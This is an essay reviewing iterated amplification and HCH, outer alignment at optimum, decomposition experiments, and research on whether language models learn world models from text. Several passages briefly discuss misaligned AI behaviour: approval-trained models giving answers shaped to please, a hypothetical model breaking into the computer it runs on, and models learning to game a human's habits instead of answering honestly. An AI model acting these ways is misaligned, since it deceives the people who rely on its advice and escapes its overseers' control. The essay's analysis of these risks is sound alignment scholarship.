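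Mistakes accumulate as the tree grows. If each of the 121 people in the small tree errs 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that nobody errs is 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%. With one more layer, there are 364 people and the chance falls to under 3%. Some errors won't matter. For example, a slightly wrong estimate of maintenance costs may not change the choice between two transport designs. But almost any error in a proof or a long calculation can invalidate the result.

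The result then depends on how many errors the people higher up can catch. Suppose three people answer every question independently from the same sub-answers, and the majority view goes up the tree. An error now gets through only if two of the three are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time, and 96% of trees have no such error. The total work rises to about 91 hours. But this works only if people make different mistakes. Three copies of the same person, or of the same model, may well share a misconception and all give the same wrong answer.

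Checking an answer is more reliable when it's easier than producing one. Someone who asks for the next stop on the shortest route can check on a map that the stop is next to the starting point. They can also ask for the same quantity in two ways and see whether the answers agree. Neither check helps with a plausible judgement that depends on thirty lower-level judgements.

Irving thought this was a weakness of amplification compared with debate. The person at the top may struggle to think of the sub-question that would reveal a flaw, whereas a debater gets rewarded for finding it. He added that a debate can sometimes be much shorter than the depth of an amplification tree, because the opponent goes straight to the branch that matters. But Barnes found that long arguments in debate can hide an error from both sides, so having an opponent doesn't remove the problem.

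### Hubinger's case for a known optimum

Hubinger values imitation because its optimum is known, but a known optimum also has to be a good one. He calls a loss function outer aligned at optimum if every model that minimises it perfectly is at least trying to do what we want. In symbols, let l* be the lowest value that the loss L can take. L is outer aligned at optimum if

for every model M* with L(M*) = l*, M* is trying to do what we want.

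The word "trying" allows for honest mistakes. HCH would still get things wrong, as people do, but Hubinger considers it aligned as long as its mistakes are honest.

No real training run reaches the lowest possible loss, but Hubinger considers what happens there because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. A loss may track what developers want while models are weak, then stop tracking it as stronger models push it lower. If developers know that the models with the lowest possible loss are fine, they can rule out one form of this problem, in which the measure fails at the extreme. A model could still go wrong before its loss gets that low, for example by behaving well in training because it has some other aim.

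The optimum of imitative amplification is HCH, a tree of people whom developers can choose, train and instruct. Hubinger contrasts imitative amplification with approval-based amplification, in which the model M proposes an answer and earns a reward if the assisted human approves.

Hubinger shows that this process doesn't end with answers that HCH would approve of. The human at the top consults a model trained to win the approval of a human who consulted an earlier model, and so on. The limit is a tree of people interspersed with models trained to win approval. If a bad answer that sounds good can win approval, the people higher in the tree are relying on advice that may have been shaped to please. The optimum can't be inspected in advance because nobody knows what answers the best such model would give.

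Developers could still try to get M to imitate H by telling H to write an answer first and then approve of M's answer only as far as it matches. Hubinger doubts this would work well, because H still sees M's answer before scoring it and may be swayed by it. He has a similar worry about debate, where the optimal behaviour is superhuman play in a game of persuading people. This is much harder to analyse than a group of people answering questions.

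People can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had, so approval-seeking models might contribute ideas that no human in HCH could supply. Hubinger accepts that this could make approval-based amplification the more capable method. It could also make the method worse, if the ideas people approve of don't work in practice.

One commenter thought no loss could satisfy the definition, because for every model with a perfect score there is another that gives the same answers but first breaks into the computer it runs on. If the loss depends only on the answers, both models are optimal. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model can affect the world as part of its output. A loss could then satisfy the definition, but it would differ from a real training loss, which measures only the text.

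The inventors of these schemes also value the advantage of supervised imitation less than Hubinger does. Irving wrote that neither he nor Christiano was happy to rely on it very heavily. Christiano and his coauthors said in 2018 that for many important applications they expected to learn a reward function from the assisted human's judgements and train the model to maximise it. That approach would lose the known optimum that supervised imitation provides.

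### Whether a tree of people is safe

Knowing that the optimum is HCH is reassuring only if HCH is safe. Hubinger argues that HCH is just a lot of humans, and that humans with careful instructions should be trustworthy. A critic replied that human society is also just a lot of humans, and it often does things that no intelligent individual would choose.

One danger is that a message containing a misleading argument or blackmail might corrupt one person in the tree, who then passes it on to others. To prevent this, designers could let each person see only short, simple messages. But people who see very little of a problem can solve it only by following rules mechanically, and together they may carry out a plan that none of them understands. Hubinger thinks people need to see a good deal of the problem, and that the restricted version could not do very much.

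He would also instruct them not to run arbitrary programs by hand in this way. Another critic pointed out that strict enough instructions can make any tree safe. For example, a tree that refuses everything except simple arithmetic would never hurt anyone. Hubinger agreed and restated his view that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be dangerous. This claim seems easier to defend, but it leaves him to show that the tree would be capable enough, rather than that it would be safe.

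### Whether it can solve hard problems

Hubinger studied the theoretical power of HCH using the debate paper's idealisation, which replaces the human with a polynomial-time program. He first proved that HCH could solve every problem in PSPACE, as debate can. In a correction, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he raised this to EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. "Weak" means that the people exchange ordinary finite messages. If the messages can also contain pointers to texts of any length, HCH can solve any problem that a computer can solve at all.

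The idea behind the EXP result can be illustrated with an enormous computation that writes symbols in a row of cells. Someone in the tree gets the question "What is in cell 7,000,000,000 at step 9,000,000,000?", which is short despite the huge numbers. The answer depends only on what was in that cell and its neighbours one step earlier, so the person asks others about those, applies a rule and reports the result. The people they ask do the same, back to step zero.

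Nobody in that tree has to be clever, but the chain of questions is nine billion steps long and a single mistake can ruin it. The people also come very close to carrying out a program mechanically, which Hubinger tells them to avoid in his safety argument. His proof therefore gives little reason to think that a tree of people would be powerful while following the safe instructions.

It is unclear whether people can always split a real problem they can't solve into problems they can. Hubinger says in the Future of Life Institute interview that some questions may not decompose, and that HCH would not be competitive on those. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave the example of designing a secure cipher. One sub-task is to try to break each candidate cipher, and a person who splits up that task has to know how codebreakers work. The tree would then be limited to known methods of attack, unless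 someone in it also knew how to split up the task of inventing new ones.

Fixing this with a search would reintroduce the approval-seeking that the scheme was supposed to avoid. H would ask M for many possible attacks and keep the one that looks best, so the search would select for H's approval. One critic of Hubinger's argument expected many problems to be like this and wanted to use pure imitation as far as possible, with approval only as a fallback.

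Christiano and colleagues argue that decomposition can be useful even when it is inefficient. If ten copies of M working together do just 10% better than one, M can still learn from the assisted human. The copies can work one after another, so a task that a team could not divide among people working in parallel may still be suitable. The copies also avoid the career concerns and rivalries that hinder human organisations. Since those organisations often outperform individuals despite such problems, Christiano and colleagues think many real tasks will decompose well enough.

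The comparison between HCH and an organisation is reasonable up to a point, but members of an organisation learn on the job and work together for years, while a person in HCH starts each question fresh. M also loses some accuracy every time it copies the assisted human, so a round makes progress only if teamwork adds more accuracy than the copying loses.

Copying becomes a deeper problem when H, with M's help, becomes too capable for M to imitate well. A commenter who had emailed with Christiano and Hubinger about this reported that Christiano saw it as a big problem for imitative amplification. If M is too small to match the assisted human, training will push it toward the closest imitation it can produce, which may not be a good answer. Suppose H writes a proof that M can't follow. M may copy the layout, the vocabulary and the confident last line, which account for most of the words, but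 get the reasoning wrong. A simpler argument within M's ability would be more useful, but it would have a higher loss because it would be less similar to H's proof.

The same commenter suggested that H could hold back, as a teacher does with a child, by making the answers gradually harder and trying an easier explanation when M stopped keeping up. The commenter got no reply on this point. This idea seems workable, but H would then be choosing answers for their effect on M, so the limit would no longer be just a tree of people trying to answer questions.

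Hubinger's February post proposes another way to help when M struggles to learn by imitation. Two copies of the assisted human debate, and M is trained partly on who wins and partly to imitate. Developers gradually reduce the weight on winning until only imitation is left. The reward helps early in training, and in the limit the optimum is again HCH. A commenter doubted that the debate would stay honest with a human in the middle. If a rock-paper-scissors player plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper, the best advice is paper half the time, scissors a third and rock a sixth, instead of an even mixture. Similarly, models might learn to correct for a human's habits instead of giving honest answers. Hubinger wasn't very worried, because he wanted the process to end in imitation anyway.

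### Experiments on decomposition

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five small computational problems with known answers. A short hand-written program took the human's place as H and split the questions by a fixed rule. The model was a Transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models, but it was trained from scratch and used a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols rather than natural language.

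In the simplest problem, the model was given a permutation, which is a rule that sends each of 64 items to another. It had to work out where an item would end up after the rule was applied up to 63 times. To find where an item is after 40 steps, H asks M where it is after 20, then asks where 20 more steps lead from there. The other four problems had similar rules.

| Problem | How H splits a question | Calls to H |
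|---|---|---|
| Repeated permutation | Asks for half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Value of a variable in a list of definitions | Looks up the definition and asks for the values it uses | 6,000 |
| Label attached to a group of connected points | Asks for a point on the way to the labelled one, then asks for the label from there | 20,000 |
| Distance between two points in a network | Asks for the first point on the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
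| Sum over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks | Fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |

H could also ask simple factual questions, such as where one step leads, and always got the right answer. When the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, H returned a question mark instead of a guess. The problems started with 8 items and grew towards 64 whenever M correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

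The researchers compared this with ordinary training on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown, although M received no correct answers except those H had assembled. It took about twice as much computation per question. The ordinary method needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. This comparison slightly overstates amplification's advantage, since M also trained on a very large number of answers. But a model that had learned to imitate H produced nearly all of them, which saved expert labour.

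Christiano and his coauthors also tracked how errors build up. M was always less accurate than the assisted H it was copying. The assisted H was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than M was at the level below, because it needed several sub-answers to all be correct. These losses were small enough for M to keep progressing through the five or so levels of the permutation problem, but they might be too large on a task with hundreds of levels, or without a perfect H.

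The experiment is good evidence that the loop can be stable when a model learns from its own assisted answers without an outside reward. The researchers chose tasks with known decompositions, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment provides no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

Three years later, OpenAI tried something closer to the real case. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang, Ziegler and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed procedure cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then summarised the summaries, until only one was left. People supervising the later stages could work from the model's earlier summaries instead of reading the book. The results were sensible, and for about 5% of books they matched the quality of summaries written by people.

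That project shared amplification's central feature, in that people supervised a task with the help of a model trained on its easier parts. But the training combined imitation with rewards for summaries that people preferred, so HCH was not its optimum. The finished model also still worked through the tree for every book, and nobody had trained it to produce the final summary in one go, as step 4 would require. Finally, the fixed procedure split the task into parts, which is easy to do for a book but hard for a research problem.

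Later work has mostly kept the tree and dropped the training. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long document outside the model and let the model write code to search it, split it and call itself on the pieces. They report that this handles inputs up to a hundred times longer than the model can normally read, and often improves answers on shorter ones. The result is encouraging for decomposition because the model chooses how to split the task, which neither the 2018 program nor the book procedure allowed. But the method changes only how the model is run and doesn't make the model itself stronger. To turn it into imitative amplification, developers would have to have a person, or a good imitation of one, split the tasks, and then train the model to give the resulting answers without calling itself.

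## What a model can learn about the world from text alone

Amplification can work only if a model can learn to copy what people write about bus routes, proofs and chip designs, including the parts that depend on how buses and chips behave. Hubinger's first premise is that text contains enough structure for this. He based it on an intuition about language and offered no experiments. Researchers have since looked inside models trained on text and other sequences for evidence that they represent the world the data came from. Philosophers have argued about whether a model trained only on text could understand anything.

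### Why prediction rewards a model of the world

Suppose a language model must predict the next word in the last chapter of a detective novel, where the inspector faces ten suspects and says, "The murderer is". A model that has learned only the style of such books can narrow the next word down to ten names. If it gives each name a probability of 0.1, its loss on the right one is 3.32 bits. A second model that has tracked who had the key, who lied about the train and who knew about the new will might give the right name a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits. Training favours the second model, even though solving crimes is not an explicit training objective.

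The clues in a detective novel are scattered across hundreds of pages. To use them, a model needs an internal representation of the house, the people, and what each of them knows and wants, which researchers call a world model. This representation also helps the model predict what the butler will say on page 90, so it lowers the loss many times in one book. A good understanding of how people lie also helps the model predict court reports and gossip.

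Solving the murder reduces the total loss very little, however. If the novel has 100,000 tokens and the average loss is 3 bits, the total is 300,000 bits, and naming the murderer saves about one part in 95,000. Grammar and vocabulary save far more, because they help on every line. A model can also get part of the saving without following the plot. In many detective stories the murderer is someone the reader has overlooked, and a model that had learned this convention might give the right name a probability of 0.4. That would lower its loss on the name from 3.32 bits to 1.32, most of the way to 0.15. A world model therefore improves prediction, but training may produce a collection of shortcuts instead.

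### Why a predictor can exceed its authors

Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, so a language model trained mostly on human writing is not necessarily limited to human ability. A mystery novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model predicting the murderer's name has to infer it from those clues. A perfect predictor would still answer an ordinary question as a person would, mistakes included.

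Text can be much harder to predict than to write. In an extreme example, a computer instantly multiplies two 500-digit prime numbers and prints the product, followed by the primes. No known method running on an existing computer could predict the primes from the product. A model that could do so would be able to break widely used encryption.

Text also includes weather readings, server logs and gene sequences. People recorded this data, but the weather, machines and evolution produced it. A model's accuracy in predicting such data depends little on how well a person could guess the next entry.

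The training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but it doesn't guarantee any. A model that can't factor large numbers will have a high loss on lines that contain them. Developers would also need a further step, perhaps reinforcement learning, to get any extra knowledge out of a base model.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between the form of an expression (the marks on the page) and what the speaker wants to communicate. What the speaker wants to communicate usually concerns something outside language, while a language model is trained only on the form.

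"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a story to illustrate the limits of learning from text alone. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place.

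The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can call it a great idea, because similar replies have followed similar messages. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with any object, and has no useful advice. Bender and Koller conclude that a sensitive enough test will always expose a system trained only on form, because "it lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world".

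The story combines the claim that the octopus doesn't know what "bear" refers to with the claim that it can't give useful advice. Hubinger's argument requires only that a model can give useful advice. The octopus is also at a disadvantage because it has read so little. A model trained on internet text, which includes wilderness guides, accounts of bear attacks and explanations of how levers work, may well be able to give sensible advice about using sticks. The islander can see the bear and pick up the stick herself, much as the engineers in Hubinger's plan would build the next AI from an oracle's answers.

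The harder case is a task nobody has written about, such as making a new tool from unfamiliar materials. Advice would have to come from understanding how the materials behave. Bender and Koller think text can't supply that understanding even in principle, but they assume this conclusion in their story, where the octopus has nothing to say.

Jacob Browning, a philosopher, and Yann LeCun made a related objection in their essay *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022). They argue that language carries only part of human knowledge. It is a compressed way of passing information between people who already share a great deal, and much of what they share comes from seeing, handling and moving through the world. A language model's knowledge, they write, "begins and ends with more words". (LeCun has since tried to put a number on the gap by comparing the volume of data in text with the volume that reaches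 a child's eyes.)

Their objection allows that text can teach a great deal, so how much it weakens Hubinger's premise depends on what text can't teach. He had already conceded fine motor control, so a model's failure to learn from text how to ride a bicycle would not weaken his premise. The objection would be much more serious if engineers and mathematicians rely, even in abstract work, on physical intuition that text can't teach, for instance when they picture how a part will bend.

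### Chalmers's case for thought without senses

These objections are part of an older debate. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols inside an AI system come to mean anything. He and others answered that symbols need a causal connection to the environment through the senses, so "red" would mean something only to a system that has seen red.

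In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers argues against the general principle that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He asks readers to imagine a "pure thinker", a being with no senses and no mental imagery. It could start with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He then goes through the candidate reasons.

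One theory is that every concept consists partly of sensory experience. Others say that all thought depends on relations to the environment, on the body or on action. Chalmers finds that in each case the evidence makes it plausible that some thought depends on these things, but the objection to text-only models works only if all thought does. The concept of red may well have a sensory component, but it's much harder to argue that the concept of two has one.

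A pure thinker could also have concepts such as cause, law, object and truth, and could use them to form scientific hypotheses about quantities related by laws. Chalmers then supposes that this being can also read and write. If it reads that Obama was president of the United States and comes from Hawaii, it can begin to think about Obama, as people think about public figures they have never met. The word "Obama" traces back through a chain of speakers to the man, so the linguistic community connects the word to the world. On this account, the octopus's word "coconut" would refer to coconuts because the islanders' word does.

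Chalmers accepts that the being could not fully grasp some concepts. He compares it to Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" correctly and state many truths about the colour without grasping it as someone who has seen it does. The being would have a similarly limited grasp of "loud", "painful" and "walking", and arguably of concepts of space.

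Chalmers's argument removes one reason for thinking that language models can't understand anything, but, as he says, it doesn't show that they do. It also provides little evidence about training. Even if a being without senses could reason well, predicting tokens might not produce one. But his view does suggest that a system that has only read should do well on abstract concepts and worse on those tied to the senses or the body.

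One can accept most of this and still deny that language models understand. *Language writ large* holds that they completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints inherent in human language at a very large scale. That may not matter to someone who wants good answers to research questions. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) proposes the more practical approach of comparing the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems. If nobody can measure a difference, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters for the questions at hand.

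### How well text conveys the senses

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison using two large collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, large or concrete they seemed. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experienced a word's meaning through each of six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body.

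The researchers gave four language models nearly the same instructions and had them rate about 4,400 words on every dimension. At first, the models replied that they had no bodies and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how strongly humans experience each word.

Because people disagree with one another about such ratings, Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between pairs of people. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

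| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Chalmers's argument would predict roughly this pattern. GPT-3.5, which learned from text, gave pleasantness ratings that had a correlation of 0.90 with average human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). But neither text-only model reached the human standard on any sensory or motor dimension. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may describe movements less often than sights and sounds, and that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body.

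Images may not explain GPT-4's better results. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it did no better than the text-only models on the sensory and motor dimensions. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a newer text model, and found it comparable to GPT-4, so GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 may come partly from scale or better training. The study used only English words, and its four main models date from 2023. Their makers have not published enough about their training to separate the effects of images, scale and better training.

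The task also measures something narrower than understanding. A model that misjudges how strongly people experience a flower through smell may still be able to design a good greenhouse, and that ability matters more for Hubinger's purposes.

Text may also contain more sensory information than the models' ratings reflect. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) reports ratings by 378 native Mandarin speakers. Simple regression models predicted these ratings from representations learned purely from language, with an average correlation of 0.62, and did better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. This is compatible with Xu's results because regression learns from some human ratings, while Xu's models received none. A text-trained system can hold much of the relevant information without being able to convert it into ratings the way people do.

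In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on human ratings of how words relate to the senses or movement. One version used ratings of 2,358 English words. They then checked whether words that people rated similarly also got similar ratings from the model. For the English version, the correlation on a separate set of words rose from 0.192 to 0.724. A version trained only on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 on the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but that version also improved on movement, from 0.105 to 0.345.

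Ratings of one set of words contain no direct facts about another set, so the model must already have had enough information about the new words to extend the pattern to them. GPT-4o-mini had also learned from images, so that information can't be attributed to text alone. The added ratings, though, were only words and numbers, supplied by people with bodies. This suggests that part of the gap exists because people seldom write such things down. If so, developers could narrow it by paying people to do so.

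The gains didn't carry over to every kind of task. When Wu and colleagues trained another version on questions and answers, it improved much less at rating words and did no better than the original model on five of the eleven dimensions. The successful versions may therefore have partly learned how to fill in a rating scale.

### Finding a game board inside a model

Researchers use ratings to compare a model's output with human judgements. To test whether a model represents the situation a text describes, they need to know the exact state of that situation, as they can with a board game.

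Othello is a game for two players on an eight-by-eight board. They take turns placing black and white discs, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the whole line to their colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs. It doesn't give the colours, and a disc may change colour several times, so a reader has to work out the current board from the whole sequence of moves.

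*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) trained a small GPT-style model on move records from the board game Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

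To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and excluded every game that began with it from the training data, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. The model's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for the board inside the model. As it reads a move, each layer of the network produces 512 numbers, called activations. Li and colleagues trained separate programs, called probes, to take these numbers and work out whether a given square was empty, black or white. The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each possible answer it computes

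score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂

where the x's are the activations and the w's are fixed weights that the probe has learned. The answer with the highest score wins. Since a linear probe can only multiply and add, it can't work out the consequences of a long series of flips by itself. If it succeeds, the model has already done most of the work.

The linear probes did badly. Even at the best layer, they misclassified 20.4% of the squares, compared with 26.7% when the network was untrained. A slightly more complex nonlinear probe got the error down to 1.7%. The same kind of probe misclassified at least 25.4% of the squares on an untrained network, so the improvement must come from what the model learned in training, not from the probe's added complexity alone.

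The linear probes failed because of how the researchers had described the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe could read the board when it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers looked for the information in the wrong form.

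A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may never use it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the activations partway through a calculation until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, then checked whether the model's predicted moves matched the altered board. They could control the model's output this way, which is much better evidence of a working world model than the probe's accuracy alone.

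The Othello experiment shows that next-token prediction can produce a representation of something the training text never describes, but not how often this happens with ordinary text. Othello has a small board and exact rules, and every move depends on the state of the board. Internet text is far messier, and many sentences are easy to predict without knowing much about their subject.

### Maps and calendars from ordinary text

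In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied linear probes to language models trained on ordinary text. The probes used a model's internal activations to estimate the latitude and longitude of a named place, or the date of a historical figure, work of art or news headline. They could do this for names that were not in the probes' training data, so the models had represented places and events roughly according to their positions in space and time.

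Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and others in which text-trained models arranged colours and spatial directions in almost the same way as models with access to images. This counts against the strongest form of the grounding objection, that a model can learn nothing about the physical world from text. Models seem able to learn the structure of colour, such as orange lying between red and yellow, from what people write about colours.

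Both are fairly easy cases, however. Neighbouring cities tend to appear in the same articles, and people from the same period in the same histories, so a rough map or calendar is a simple way to improve predictions. Finding a map with a probe also doesn't show that the model would use it to plan a journey. Researchers can test for use by altering the activations, as Li's team did, or by seeing how the model uses its knowledge on a new task.

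### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that if a probe can extract several different descriptions of the world from the same activations, its success doesn't tell us which one the model relies on. They instead train a model a little further on a small dataset for a new task and observe how it generalises. If a model relies on the state of the Othello board, it should treat two games that lead to the same board alike.

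Write φ(x) for the board that a sequence of moves x leads to, and m(x) for the model's answer after the extra training. The test uses two quantities:

respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) ), when φ(x) = φ(x′)

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) ), when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Here P is a probability over many pairs of games and many small datasets. A good world model should score highly on both measures, because a model that gave every game the same answer would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. Both measures are rescaled so that 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Each dataset gives every board a random label of 0 or 1, so the board is the only reliable guide to the answer.

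A transformer trained on Othello game records chose a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with no Othello training scored higher on both, at 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model was especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. This makes sense because it could ignore the differences between such boards when predicting the next move.

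Another of their tests had a more favourable result. They trained models to predict things like which player had more discs on the board. The transformer with Othello training was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without it, so learning from game records clearly helped with a question about the whole board. The information that Li's probes found seems to be real and useful, but the model doesn't use it consistently when it has only a few examples to learn from.

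The better-known experiment concerns planets. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits accurately from geometric patterns, such as the fact that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that also applies to other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², gives the force F between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also learn this law, or only the patterns of planetary motion that Kepler described.

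One study simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position of each planet. The training data consisted only of coordinates, with no ordinary text. The model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not been trained on. The study then trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched its predictions.

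They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. Three left out distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. All five formulas describe a single model's predictions, so they may differ partly because the search had no simple pattern to find, but either way the model had not learned the law.

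A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so no model could learn that mass from the coordinates. The researchers allowed for this by giving the model the true force at two moments in each test system. Because the masses don't change, the model only had to work out how the force varies with distance. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed too.

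The experiment is good evidence that a model can predict extremely well without learning the underlying law. But Hubinger's premise is about what the data contain, and a model can fail to find what is there. Whether it succeeds evidently depends a great deal on the choice of learner. Vafa and colleagues note that other researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data by building his laws of motion into the design of the network. In a simpler test of tracking a position along a line of five squares, an older type of network called an LSTM scored 0.78 for respecting state, while a transformer trained on the same data scored 0.48.

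Unlike coordinates, ordinary text also contains explanations of what people have discovered, which supports the premise. Newton wrote his law down, and thousands of textbooks explain it, so a language model can learn the law by reading and doesn't have to discover it. But this helps only with what people already know. Hubinger wanted his system to help design better AI, and if that depends on principles nobody has found, the model would be in much the same position as the one trained only on orbits.

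A model that knows a physical law must also recognise when to use it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of positions for a planet orbiting a sun, along with ten true values of the force, and asked them to predict the remaining values. The researchers described the orbit in the prompt but didn't tell the models that the values were forces. A physics student might multiply each value by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, notice that the result hardly changes, and recognise gravity. The models mostly made poor predictions, and the formulas that best fitted their answers were wrong.

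All three models had certainly read about Newton's law, but they did not apply that knowledge to an unlabelled column of numbers. None had learned from text alone, so a lack of pictures can't explain their failure. The test was small, with five solar systems and no extra training, and newer models have since replaced all three.

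## What images, video and physical experience add

Hubinger set aside abilities that text plainly can't teach, such as fine motor control, so his claim can survive any number of failures there. It would be in trouble if images, video or physical experience also made models better at proofs, programs and plans. A team that trained only on text would then fall behind on the very work it wanted the system for. (On his wider definition, which lets language include embedded pictures and video, only physical experience would be missing.)

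### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun has argued for years that text carries too little information about the world. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised a reported $1 billion to build an alternative to language models, so he now has a commercial stake in the argument. He gave the latest version of it at the 2026 RAISE Summit in Paris. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimated that the internet holds roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. He said a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision alone.

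Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, an interview with LeCun, sets out the steps. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres running to the brain, and each fibre carries about one byte per second. With two eyes, that gives

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The figure for text is also about right. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, lists more than 32 trillion training tokens for V4, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At around four bytes per token, that is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

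An earlier version of LeCun's calculation gave a very different result. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records a version in which the text came to 10¹³ bytes and each nerve fibre carried ten bytes per second, so the child had seen fifty times more data than the biggest models. The estimate for text has since risen tenfold, and the estimate for each fibre has fallen tenfold. LeCun still draws the same conclusion, but the amounts of data no longer support it by themselves. If a child and a language model receive about the same amount of data, whatever the child knows and the model doesn't must come from the kind of data, from how each of them learns, or from what the child was born with.

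Bytes are also probably the wrong thing to count. A child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes on LeCun's figures, as much as a hundred long novels, and learns almost nothing. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks this helps, because a model can learn from prediction only if the parts of its data are related. A file of random bytes can't be compressed and contains nothing to learn. This is a fair reply, but it also means that neither the raw size of a dataset nor its compressed size measures how much a model could learn from it.

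A different unit gives a very different answer. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) counted one second of video as roughly 30 tokens of text in *Will we run out of data?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI. At that rate, the child's 16,000 hours come to 1.7 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek V4's training data. They chose the rate to compare stocks of data, not to measure what children learn. But if the choice of unit can change the comparison by a factor of more than ten thousand, we can't learn much from it.

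Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. Frank (2023) puts a soft upper limit on the speech around a child at a million words a month, or 60 million words by the age of five. DeepSeek V4's training data would be about 400,000 times that. One explanation is that sight, touch and movement make up the difference, as LeCun would expect. Another is that brains learn more from each word.

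A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that comparisons of how much data humans and AI models learn from should include blind and deafblind people, who receive much less sensory data. Some people who have been blind since infancy become mathematicians and programmers, so the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data can't be essential for abstract thought. This doesn't show that text would be enough, because blind children still touch things, move around and find out what happens when they drop a cup.

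### Why video is harder to learn from

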